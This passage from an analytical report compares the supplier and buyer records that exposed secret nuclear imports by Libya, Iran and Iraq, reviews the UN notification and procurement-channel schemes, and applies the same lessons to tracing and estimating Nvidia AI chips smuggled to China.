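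Particles are better evidence than a late confirmation on paper, because a buyer can copy an exporter's figures but can't easily reproduce the dust on the exporter's machines. But a match shows only that the particles could have come with the parts, and Iran could still have enriched some uranium itself. A clear mismatch would have been more informative, because Iran would then have needed another explanation. Pakistan also chose which components to provide, so the IAEA had less control than if it had sampled the original workshops itself.

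### Finding imports and confirming them

Supplier records mainly confirmed what governments had already admitted. The producers of the concentrate gave the IAEA information, and the makers of Libya's conversion plant provided information about the equipment. Officials in the supplier's country confirmed the delivery of the first two L-2 centrifuges. Another company confirmed that the conversion projects it had discussed with Libya in the 1980s had never gone ahead.

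The agency's choice of words reflects how much evidence it had. It calls a statement "consistent" if it agrees with everything the agency knows, and "not inconsistent" if there is too little information to confirm it but nothing credible contradicts it. The agency found Libya's account of the conversion plant "consistent", but its account of the early deal with Khan only "not inconsistent". Libya blamed repeated reorganisations for the loss of its documents from that period.

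Outside evidence also showed that the 2003 disclosure was incomplete. The outline left out Libya's dealings with the network before 1995, which the IAEA learned about from network members in early 2007. It also omitted designs for a small reprocessing plant and other facilities. After the IAEA raised the matter, Libya gave it access to the designs on microfiche in December 2006. The agency traced some of the engineers who had worked on them in 1986. They knew the work was secret and that the plants were for a hot, dry climate, but nobody had told them who the customer was.

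Intelligence agencies can find a trade that its participants hide from their governments, which is why they knew about Khan's network before the IAEA did. But they decide when to share what they know, and their evidence may be incomplete. Defections and voluntary disclosures can reveal much more at once, but the IAEA cannot count on them. Comparing records is slower and covers less, but the IAEA can do it routinely for any country whose suppliers report.

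### What today's rules would catch

The rules have improved most for uranium. If Libya had had an additional protocol, its declaration of stocks would have included the 587 tonnes it imported before 1980, because stocks must be declared whatever their date of import. Iran's purchase from China would probably also come to light earlier now, because all five nuclear-weapon states have binding agreements on reporting exports. The IAEA would list the missing receipt in its next communication to Iran. But these states' reporting rules have thresholds, and both Iran's purchase and the Soviet samples were far below one effective kilogram. The IAEA might still learn of a sale that small only if a state reported it voluntarily.

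The Libyan conversion plant would fall under Annex II today. A manufacturer might honestly tell its government that the plant was going to the intermediary's country. If that country had a protocol and the IAEA asked it to confirm the delivery, it would truthfully reply that no plant had arrived. The discrepancy would be the first sign that the plant had gone elsewhere.

Fitzpatrick describes how the German dealer Alfred Hempel diverted about 15 tonnes of Norwegian heavy water, meant for West Germany, to India in 1983 through Switzerland and Dubai. Hempel often kept his consignments just below 1,000 kilograms, the amount at which some transfers required notification. The Annex II limit of 200 kilograms of deuterium is almost the same, equivalent to about 1,000 kilograms of heavy water, but it applies to the total shipped to each country in a year. Fifteen tonnes sent within a year would therefore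 appear in the exporter's reports however the dealer divided them, and the named recipient could say that the heavy water had never arrived.

Today's rules would do much less against Khan's network. Pakistan has no comprehensive safeguards agreement and no duty to report its equipment exports to the IAEA. Governments with an additional protocol must report exports of listed centrifuge parts, but first they have to know that a local workshop is making them. The machine tools might not be on any list, and customs data would show them going to Dubai. Libya also received full sets of L-1 and L-2 drawings on two compact discs, and Annex II does not cover drawings. To detect these purchases, the IAEA would still need a supplier to report a strange order or an intelligence agency to share what it knows.

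In the table below, time to discovery runs from the first delivery in each row to the IAEA's confirmation or the first public evidence. "Not known" means the published accounts above are inconclusive on that point.

| Import | Supplier | Reports before discovery | What exposed it | Time to discovery | Under today's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: natural uranium compounds, before 1991 | Not known | Not known | Not known for each purchase; inspections after the 1991 war exposed the wider programme | Not known | Earlier, if the supplier reported |
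| Libya: 587 tonnes of uranium in concentrate, 1978–80 | Niger | None from Libya, which had no duty | Libya's disclosure; producers' documents confirmed it | About 25 years | Earlier, as a declared stock |
| Libya: 56 kg of uranium in four compounds, 1985 | Soviet Union | None from Libya; Soviet report not known | Libya's disclosure | Nearly 19 years | Uncertain, because the amount is so small |
| Libya: conversion plant, from 1986 | Japanese company, through an intermediary | None from Libya, which had no duty | Libya's disclosure | About 17 years | Earlier, if the maker's government reported it |
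| Iran: 1,800 kg of uranium compounds, 1991 | China | None from Iran; Chinese report not known | Supplier's confirmation | 11 to 12 years | Probably earlier |
| Iran: two containers of P-1 centrifuges, 1994–95 | Khan network | None known | Inspectors' visit after press reports | 8 to 9 years | Probably missed |
| Libya: 20 L-1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more, from 1997 | Khan network, mainly from Pakistan | None known | Libya's disclosure | About 6 years | Probably missed |
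| Libya: about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, 2000–01 | Khan network; origin unconfirmed | None from Libya | Libya's disclosure | About 3 years | Probably missed |
| Libya: 16 kg of mislabelled uranium compounds, 2002 | Unconfirmed | None from Libya | IAEA's work in Libya after the disclosure | 1 to 2 years | Probably missed |
| Libya: L-2 components, from December 2002 | Khan network, from several countries | None known | Intelligence and a seizure, then Libya's disclosure | About 10 months | Missed, unless the makers' governments knew |

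## When buyer and seller both had to give notice: Iraq and Iran

Under the Additional Protocol, an exporter's report can reach the IAEA months after the goods have left, and the importer reports only if the IAEA asks. The UN Security Council set stricter rules for Iraq and Iran, which both had a record of secret purchases. From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers each had to give notice of sales of listed goods before shipment. From 2016, a country needed the Council's approval before selling such goods to Iran.

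### Iraq: two notices for one sale

The UN Security Council placed Iraq under a trade embargo in 1990. After the 1991 war, it sent the IAEA to dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to do the same for chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. Both bodies would need a way to monitor Iraq's imports once the embargo ended. The Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (1995) sets out the plan they designed with its sanctions committee. The Council approved the plan on 27 March 1996 in Resolution 1051.

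Suppose an Iraqi refinery wants to buy pumps on the list. Iraq files a notice at a UN monitoring centre in Baghdad, which forwards it to a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA in New York. The unit gives the sale a number, which Iraq passes on to the seller. The seller's government then sends the unit its own notice, on a separate form, before the pumps leave. The notices identify the supplier, the item, the end user or consignee, and the expected shipping date.

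The planners expected Iraq and its suppliers to describe the same item in different words. The shared number linked their notices anyway, so a difference in the descriptions raised a question about the goods but did not prevent a match. This avoids the problem that renamed batches cause in the IAEA's transit matching.

Under Annex II, an importer sees the exporter's figures before confirming them, whereas Iraq had to write its notice first. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a history by the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, describes the advantage of keeping the two accounts separate. In earlier inspections, Iraq knew that the UN had information from some of its suppliers but did not know how much, so it often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of. A buyer and a seller could still agree on a false description, and the seller's government might not notice.

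The lists covered specialised equipment and dual-use goods and technology for all four kinds of weapons. Iraq had to report everything on them, including items described only in general terms, while suppliers' governments had to report only the items that the lists identified specifically. An Iraqi notice with no matching supplier's notice was therefore not necessarily suspicious. A supplier's notice with no matching Iraqi one was a clearer sign of trouble, because Iraq had to report anything that its suppliers' governments had to report.

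The plan also required a transit country to tell the joint unit if it learned that goods on its territory were now going to Iraq. According to UNMOVIC, an agent for Iraq's missile establishments had used such a route between 1993 and 1995, buying guidance parts in one country and shipping them to another through a chain of private companies. Authorities there intercepted one shipment on its way to Iraq, and Iraq then handed over parts from earlier deliveries. The transit rule would not have helped until those authorities discovered the real destination.

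Inspectors could meet the goods at the border, tag them and check them again at the place of use. They could also search anywhere else in Iraq without notice. Iraq had to keep the contracts, shipping documents and letters of credit, and send copies along with the goods. If inspectors found a listed item that Iraq had failed to announce, there was a "strong presumption" that Iraq had bought it for a prohibited purpose.

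The joint unit could also add up the notices, which the IAEA cannot do with an importer's purchases under Annex II. If Iraq was buying more of a dual-use item than its permitted industries needed, the UN would first tell Iraq to stop and then advise all other states not to sign new contracts for that item.

### What the joint unit received

The *Security Council Resolution on approval of the mechanism for monitoring Iraqi imports* (1996) gave Iraq no more than 60 days to start sending notices. Other states would start when the UN and the IAEA considered them ready. In April 1997, UNSCOM (1997) reported that the full system had been working for six months.

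By October 1997 the joint unit had received notice of about 75 transactions, according to UNSCOM (1997). It received notice of about 50 more by April 1998, bringing the total to about 125. Most of these additional transactions were under the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods and spare parts. The mechanism required only notice, so the joint unit had no approvals or refusals to count. While the embargo lasted, the sanctions committee decided separately whether a sale could go ahead.

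Even this small number of notified transactions strained the system. The export and import team carried out about 130 inspections in the six months to October 1997, more than the total number of transactions notified since the system began. UNSCOM (1998) warned that applying the procedures fully would take significant additional resources, and that this need would matter much more once the Council eased the embargo. It found that suppliers' governments generally cooperated but were still unsure which goods they had to report.

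The totals do not show how many sales had notices from both buyer and seller, so outsiders cannot calculate a match rate. The notices were confidential. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* includes them among the sensitive records that the UN had to deal with when it closed UNMOVIC.

Inspectors inside Iraq found the discrepancies that did become public. Between 1996 and 1998, they found several times that Iraqi facilities had acquired listed dual-use goods outside the mechanism. Iraq said the facilities had bought them on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders. This explained who had sold the goods, but not why nobody had announced the imports.

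In April 1997 UNSCOM also reported that six months of inspections had found several hundred pieces of dual-use equipment missing from Iraq's declarations about its sites. Some may have been in the country for years, so the figure is not a count of missing import notices.

### One set of notices after 1998

Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998, as UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records, and the inspectors left in December. Iraq also stopped sending notices, while its suppliers' governments kept sending them, according to UNMOVIC's *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001).

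The suppliers' notices were still useful. UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) explains that staff used them to list the goods inspectors would have to find or account for when they returned. Shortly before inspections resumed in November 2002, Iraq handed over notices it had kept writing since 1999 but had not sent. The UN could then compare the two sets of notices, but it was years too late to inspect the goods at the border.

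Iraq had meanwhile rebuilt its purchasing network. It imported at least 380 engines for SA-2 missiles through a state trading company, a local trader and a foreign trader. Some of its purchases from these years went into missiles that UNMOVIC judged in February 2003 to be prohibited. Iraq also bought chemical and biological goods outside the UN's mechanisms, but it later declared most of them, and UNMOVIC found no evidence that it had used them for weapons. The presumption of a prohibited purpose would therefore have been wrong, or at least unproven, for many of these goods.

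UNMOVIC considers the mechanism efficient but less effective without inspectors on the ground. UNSCOM (1994) had likewise warned that no single part of its monitoring system, including the notices, would be enough. However, UNMOVIC had helped run the system it was judging, and its account relies on Iraq's own 2002 declaration. The account also leaves out nuclear goods, which were the IAEA's responsibility, so it is weak evidence of how well the mechanism would have caught centrifuge parts.

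### Iran: permission before each sale

From 2008 the UN Security Council banned exports to Iran of goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, as Spector recounts. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Resolution 2231 replaced the ban with a procurement channel. A sale could go ahead if the Council approved it in advance, case by case, on the recommendation of a Joint Commission of the parties to the deal (UN Security Council, 2016).

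The exporting country's government submitted the application. It described the goods, named the seller and the buyer, and stated where and how the buyer would use them. It also included an end-use certificate from an Iranian authority. Iran thus vouched for each purchase, but its certificate was part of the exporting country's application, so reviewers had no separate Iranian account to compare with it.

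The Joint Commission's Procurement Working Group reviewed the application. Its members had 20 working days to approve or reject it, and any of them could ask for ten more. If nobody objected, the group recommended approval. A single objection usually blocked the application, because only a consensus in the Joint Commission could overcome it. After delivery, the IAEA could visit the places where Iran used Trigger List items, and the exporting state could check how Iran used dual-use goods.

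Few applications arrived. The figures below come from half-yearly reports in UN Security Council (2016, 2017, 2018) and the next report in the series. They count the working group's recommendations, which still needed the Council's approval.

| Period (approximate) | Applications | Exporting states | Recommended for approval | Withdrawn | Still under review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2016 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
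| First half of 2017 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| First half of 2018 | 13 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Second half of 2018 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Of the three applications still open in mid-2018, exporting states later withdrew two and the group recommended against one. The final result for that half-year was eight recommendations for approval, four withdrawals and one refusal. A government that expects an objection may prefer to withdraw its application, so the number of refusals probably understates how often members had doubts.

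In *Iran's Procurement Channel (Part 2)*, DeLozier and Henderson (2018) count 37 applications, mostly from Germany, from the channel's start to June 2018. Five more in the following half-year brought the total to 42 by the end of 2018. Most concerned dual-use goods for industries such as car manufacturing, oil and medicine, and only one or two were for Iran's declared nuclear programme. In the best-known dispute, the United Kingdom blocked a three-year contract under which Kazakhstan would have sold Iran 950 tons of uranium concentrate.

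The United States left the deal in May 2018 and took no further part in the reviews. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 28 May 2025 from the President of the Security Council* (2025) contains the Joint Commission's report on the working group for December 2024 to May 2025. The group met five times in those months, bringing its total to 99 meetings, but had no applications to review. The channel ended in September 2025, when France, Germany and the United Kingdom brought back the earlier UN sanctions, including the ban on dual-use exports. Iran, Russia and China dispute that the sanctions' return was valid.

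### What a low count can show

Some sellers bypassed the channel. In April 2018 the United Arab Emirates told the UN that it had seized four shipments to Iran since May 2016, each containing goods that required approval but had not received it. The goods included tungsten. A week later the United States reported unapproved transfers of carbon fibre and an aluminium alloy, both of which can be used in centrifuges.

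DeLozier and Henderson see the low number of applications as a further sign of secret purchasing. They accept that some goods for the nuclear sites at Fordow and Arak were exempt, and that Iran may have bought items just below the control thresholds, but they think routine maintenance alone should have produced more applications. They also criticise the rule that made the supplier responsible for applying, because it let Iran claim ignorance when an unapproved shipment was caught.

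The seizures are much better evidence than the low count. If sellers send in 12 applications in a year, Iran could have bought 12 listed items and hidden none, or bought 120 and hidden 108. The count would also be low if companies and banks avoided Iran for fear of American sanctions, which is a plausible reason for the empty agenda of 2025. Ignorance of the rules may have contributed, though the UN's web page on the resolution had at least 70,000 views in its first months.

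To estimate the hidden share, inspectors would need a sample of listed goods chosen without knowing which ones had approval. If 18 of 20 such items in Iranian factories had no approval, most purchases would probably be bypassing the channel. The Iraqi mechanism allowed searches of this kind. The Iranian channel's own end-use checks covered only goods whose sellers had applied, so they missed purchases made outside the channel, which mattered most. Seizures can't replace such a sample, because customs officers stop shipments they already suspect.

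The applications were more useful for checking individual items than as a count. If an inspector found a listed pump in Iran, it should have been covered by an approved application or an exemption, or delivered before the channel opened. If it met none of these conditions, someone had broken the rules, no matter how many other sellers had applied.

### Comparison with Annex II

| | Annex II | Iraq, Resolution 1051 | Iran, Resolution 2231 |
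|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Up to five months after export | Before shipment | Before shipment, with approval |
| Who reports | Exporting state; importer only if the IAEA asks | Iraq and the exporting state, separately | Exporting state, with an Iranian end-use certificate |
| Goods | Specified nuclear equipment and materials | Listed nuclear, chemical, biological and missile goods, including dual-use goods and technology | Goods and technology on both Nuclear Suppliers Group lists, with exemptions |
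| Access after delivery | IAEA visits to locations the importer has confirmed | Tags, border checks and searches anywhere without notice | IAEA visits for Trigger List items; checks by the exporting state for dual-use goods |
| An item with no record | The IAEA asks for an explanation | Presumed to be for a prohibited purpose | A breach, but the duty to apply was the supplier's |

Advance notice matters most for goods that are easy to move. An inspector who knows the arrival date can record a pump's serial number at the border. If the first report comes five months after the pump arrives, the pump could be in another building, and the inspector has only the buyer's account of where it has been.

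### Why both systems needed the Security Council

The IAEA could not have introduced either system by itself. Its Board had refused in 1992 to make even after-the-fact export reports universal, and states can decline to sign an Additional Protocol. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1051 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind every state, so exporters outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group also had to give notice. A secret buyer is likely to turn to these exporters when the group's members refuse to sell.

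The two buyers also had unusually strong reasons to accept. Iraq had lost a war and could not expect an end to the embargo without monitoring. Iran gained relief from sanctions and a legal way to buy goods that the Council had banned. One speaker in the UN Security Council debate on Resolution 1051 argued that the mechanism would eventually help Iraq by encouraging states and companies to trade with it. This is plausible, because an exporter takes less risk if inspectors will follow the goods. But a country that can already buy pumps freely would gain little from such a mechanism and would have to accept searches without notice.

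Iraq was compelled to give notice, but its notices stopped after 1998. Its suppliers' governments continued because their duty did not depend on Iraq's cooperation, which is a good reason to require notice from the seller. The purchases on Iraq's "local market" and the shipments seized in the Emirates show why the buyer should also have to give notice. A seller's government may not know about a sale, and a buyer with no duty to report it can say that reporting was someone else's job.

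## What records exist of AI chip shipments, and what they have shown

No treaty obliges governments to report exports of AI chips, and no international agency compares the seller's account with the buyer's. The chips are processors used to train and run AI models, and most of the disputed ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Anyone tracing a GPU has to rely on company files, customs data and, in some cases, criminal evidence.

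### From the foundry to the data centre

A foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, makes many copies of a processor on one silicon wafer. A packaging plant then puts each copy, called a die, into a package beside stacks of fast memory, according to *AI chip components documentation* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry. Manufacturers mount the packages on boards, and server makers such as Supermicro and Gigabyte build the boards into servers or whole racks. The server maker or a distributor sells these to the company that runs the data centre.

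Practices differ between companies, but each step usually leaves a record:

| Step | Record | Holder | Serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Order and production records | Foundry and chip designer | Wafer and lot numbers only |
| Packaging | Test and delivery records | Packaging plant and chip designer | Sometimes an identifier in the chip |
| Server assembly | Production record of the parts in each server | Server maker | Yes, for boards and servers |
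| Sale | Order, invoice, statement of the final user, any export licence | Seller, buyer, licensing authority | Often only model and quantity |
| Transport | Waybill and customs declarations | Carrier and customs authorities | Rarely |
| Data centre | Inventory and inspection reports | Operator, sometimes Nvidia | Yes |

The serial numbers are therefore mostly in private hands, while the records that governments collect at the border rarely include them.

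Serial numbers are most useful for tracing a machine after someone has found it. In November 2026 Gigabyte confirmed that it had assembled a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data centre. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), the company traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had the necessary export permits and that the customer had signed a promise not to divert the equipment. The paperwork for this first delivery was apparently in order, and the serial numbers showed that the rack had been moved since then but did not identify who moved it.

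Labels on the outside of a server are less reliable. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, Allen cited a press investigation that found smugglers had copied serial numbers onto other servers before an inspection.

Foundries offer even less to trace, because their records name the company that ordered the dies but not necessarily the one that will use them. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, TSMC has helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of US rules. A check that starts with finished servers would miss all of these dies.

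### Ordinary computers under the same codes

Customs data are hard to use for AI chips because the goods change codes as they move along the supply chain. HS heading 8542 covers integrated circuits, 8473 computer parts and 8471 computers. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* puts Nvidia's accelerators under 8473.30 and its servers under 8471.50. A single GPU could cross one border as a chip, a second on a board and a third inside a server, so adding up the three headings would count it three times.

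Analysts also choose different codes. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31 for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers, so its server total could leave out servers that traders declare under 8471.50. World imports under 8542.31 were $304 billion in 2023, but that figure includes processors for all sorts of products. World Trade Atlas warns that such codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs.

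Price is a better clue for identifying AI servers than pressure transducers, at least for single shipments. In one American case, a buyer paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, or $281,000 each, and few other computers cost that much. But Taiwan's public export figures combine AI servers with laptops. If Taiwan exports one such server in the same month as 1,000 laptops at $800 each, the average price is only about $1,080.

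Nvidia's accounts don't resolve the uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025, raising alarm* (2025) points out that the company now reports revenue by the customer's billing location, not by where the goods went. If a cloud company pays from an office in Singapore for servers in Malaysia, the sale is correctly counted under Singapore in Nvidia's accounts and under Malaysia in customs data.

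Press coverage of Taiwan's exports in 2025 shows how easily these figures cause confusion. Articles citing Taiwanese trade data valued the goods sent to Malaysia in March at $1.87 billion, $1.96 billion and $2.40 billion. The $1.96 billion figure was for "GPUs" and the other two were for computer systems, but the categories probably overlap a great deal.

All three figures were far higher than a year before. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts imports at $6.45 billion for January to April 2025, compared with $4.88 billion for all of 2024. Some commentators suspected that Malaysia was passing the chips on to China. But Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers had reason to hurry because a new US rule on chip exports was due to take effect on 15 May. A sharp rise in imports is a good reason to check what left the country afterwards,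 but it isn't a discrepancy, because no other record contradicts it.

Customs records can still give a rough picture of the whole market. Epoch AI combines them with estimates of domestic production to work out where AI chips have gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the chips' computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

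### Servers missing from Malaysia's exports

In September 2026, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reported a discrepancy in mirror statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The relative gap is about 145%, far more than freight costs and late arrivals normally produce.

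With AI chips, the buyer's customs records may be more accurate than the exporter's. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so an importer there has little reason to hide servers from Chinese customs, while a smuggler in Malaysia has a strong reason to hide them on the way out. In the nuclear cases, the buyer's government usually had the most to conceal.

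Juniewicz is right to say only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, because legal re-exports of ordinary Malaysian servers through Hong Kong could produce the same gap. Data on Malaysian exports to Hong Kong under the same codes would help test this explanation. Even if they ruled it out, national totals would not show which chips the servers contained or who sent them.

Records of individual shipments can provide those details, but so far they have revealed only small amounts of trade. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) identified six shipments of restricted GPUs to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. C4ADS (2026), the non-profit that also traced Pakistani buyers through shipment records, found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023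 to 2025.

C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, so its count would miss traders who described a server as something else on the customs form. It also searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These records come from the final buyer, so they can confirm that a chip reached China even when every customs declaration was false.

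### What exposed the known cases

The largest cases became public through prosecutions and press investigations. In the table, "not known" means that the accounts cited here do not identify the record that exposed the false statement. Most of the charges remain unproven.

| Case | Amount | Record in question | What contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore, early 2025 | About $390 million | Statements to server suppliers about the final users | Not known |
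| Janford Realtor, United States, November 2025 | Hundreds of GPUs | Shipping documents and contracts | Payments from China pointed to another buyer |
| Megaspeed, press investigation | About 50,000 GPUs | Import records | Nvidia's count at the data centres |
| Supermicro, United States, March 2026 | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted | Orders from a company in Southeast Asia | The company could not have stored or used so many servers |
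| Kuala Lumpur airport, June 2026 | 72 servers, about $13 million | Declaration as computer components | Customs inspection |
| Kuala Lumpur airport, October 2026 | 30 servers, about $12 million | Declaration as electrical components | Customs inspection |
| Earthmade Computer, United States, October 2026 | Over $300 million | Final destination given to manufacturers | Not known |
| Rack in Shanghai, November 2026 | 72 chips | The buyer's promise not to divert | Serial numbers and financing documents |

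Singapore's prosecutors charged the three men with fraud for misleading server suppliers, according to Fortune (2025). American prosecutors make a similar allegation against the owner of Earthmade Computer. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that he allegedly gave the manufacturers a false final destination and sent the servers to Malaysia and Singapore first. Comparing the seller's records with the first buyer's would not have revealed this, because the servers did arrive in those countries.

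The Janford case shows the value of payment records. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) describes a company with a property firm's name that bought GPUs and paid its suppliers with money from China. Customs statistics would not include the company's name or the source of its money.

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors charged a senior vice president, a sales manager and a contractor. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they allegedly used fabricated documents and set up bogus equipment for audits. The vice president has pleaded not guilty. Supermicro, which prosecutors did not charge, said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating. The company that placed the orders allegedly lacked the space to store or use the servers,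 which is the same kind of inconsistency as a surplus of rotor tubes. An auditor might have noticed this by comparing the orders with the buyer's floor space and electricity supply, but could have missed it by only counting machines, since the count could have included the bogus ones.

Investigators sometimes find better evidence in messages on the participants' phones than in any trade record. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes such messages. Messages can show what people intended, which a mismatch in quantities cannot, but investigators usually need a suspect before they can read them.

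The Megaspeed case comes closest to the IAEA's method of comparing receipts with stock. Bloomberg reported that this Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but that Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is 37% of the imports. Some of these GPUs may have been in storage, in transit or at a location that Nvidia did not visit. Unlike the two totals, a list of the serial numbers that Nvidia found would show which GPUs to look for.

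Malaysian customs officers found both airport shipments without needing a second record. The Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* (2026), seizures from the syndicate totaled more than $25 million, about 1% of the value of the Supermicro orders.

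### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The researchers extrapolated from known sellers and transactions instead of counting chips.

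Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the calculation, which it partly reuses:

smuggled chips = number of sellers in China × chips per seller per year

Journalists had found between 70 and 100 sellers of restricted chips. The model uses ranges of 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips each, give 118,000. The result depends mainly on the number of chips per seller, which varies far more than the number of sellers and is harder for a journalist to check.

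Epoch AI's own median estimate is that the AI chips smuggled up to the end of 2025 amounted to 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured in calculations per second. The estimate combines a version of the seller calculation with a second one based on reported diversions.

For the second calculation, they listed alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to account for undetected cases. They guessed that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%. The true amount would be ten times what investigators found if they detect 10% of it, and 25% more if they detect 80%.

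The evidence for that detection rate is thin. The researchers based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling. The Supermicro and Megaspeed allegations also account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in their list of cases. Epoch AI acknowledges this uncertainty, and its model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing GPUs went to China.

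ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the work of a publication about China and technology that has also estimated smuggling. Epoch AI compares its own yearly results with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk (90% ranges in brackets):

| Year | Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
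| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three estimates are not independent, so their closeness is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. If the assumed sales per seller are wrong, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

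Epoch AI estimates both how many AI chips manufacturers have sold and how many known owners hold. Its sales database had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Subtracting known holdings from sales gives only an estimate of the chips held by others. Companies often don't disclose exact sales, so the sales data come from financial reports and analysts' estimates.

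The errors in ownership figures are too large to estimate smuggled chips by subtraction. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other" owners. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts the mistake at around one million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the total, which is more than the median estimate of all chips smuggled to China. When Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership figures two weeks later, it used its separate smuggling estimate.

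### The rules at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, Nvidia could not sell its Blackwell chips to China, while the US government considered sales of the older H200 case by case. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes President Trump's condition that 25% of the H200 revenue go to the United States. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s.

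Until November, sellers could generally send advanced chips to Malaysia and Singapore without a US licence. The Rakyat Post reports that the United States tightened its licensing rules for Southeast Asia on 19 November, and that interim rules apply to Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Singapore and Brazil. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries. A licence application gives the US government its own record of the buyer and intended use. For these sales, that information may previously have existed only in company files.

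American law did not yet require sellers to verify a chip's location after delivery. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would change this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland describes a requirement to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

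The Chip Security Act's sponsors emphasise location checks, but the text leaves the Commerce Department considerable choice. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, under which periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site would be enough. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the department would have a year to write rules for reporting unauthorised movements and changes of user, and could waive some requirements if they harmed American competitiveness.

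Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports, while the IAEA can only request such information. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, and sent it to the House.

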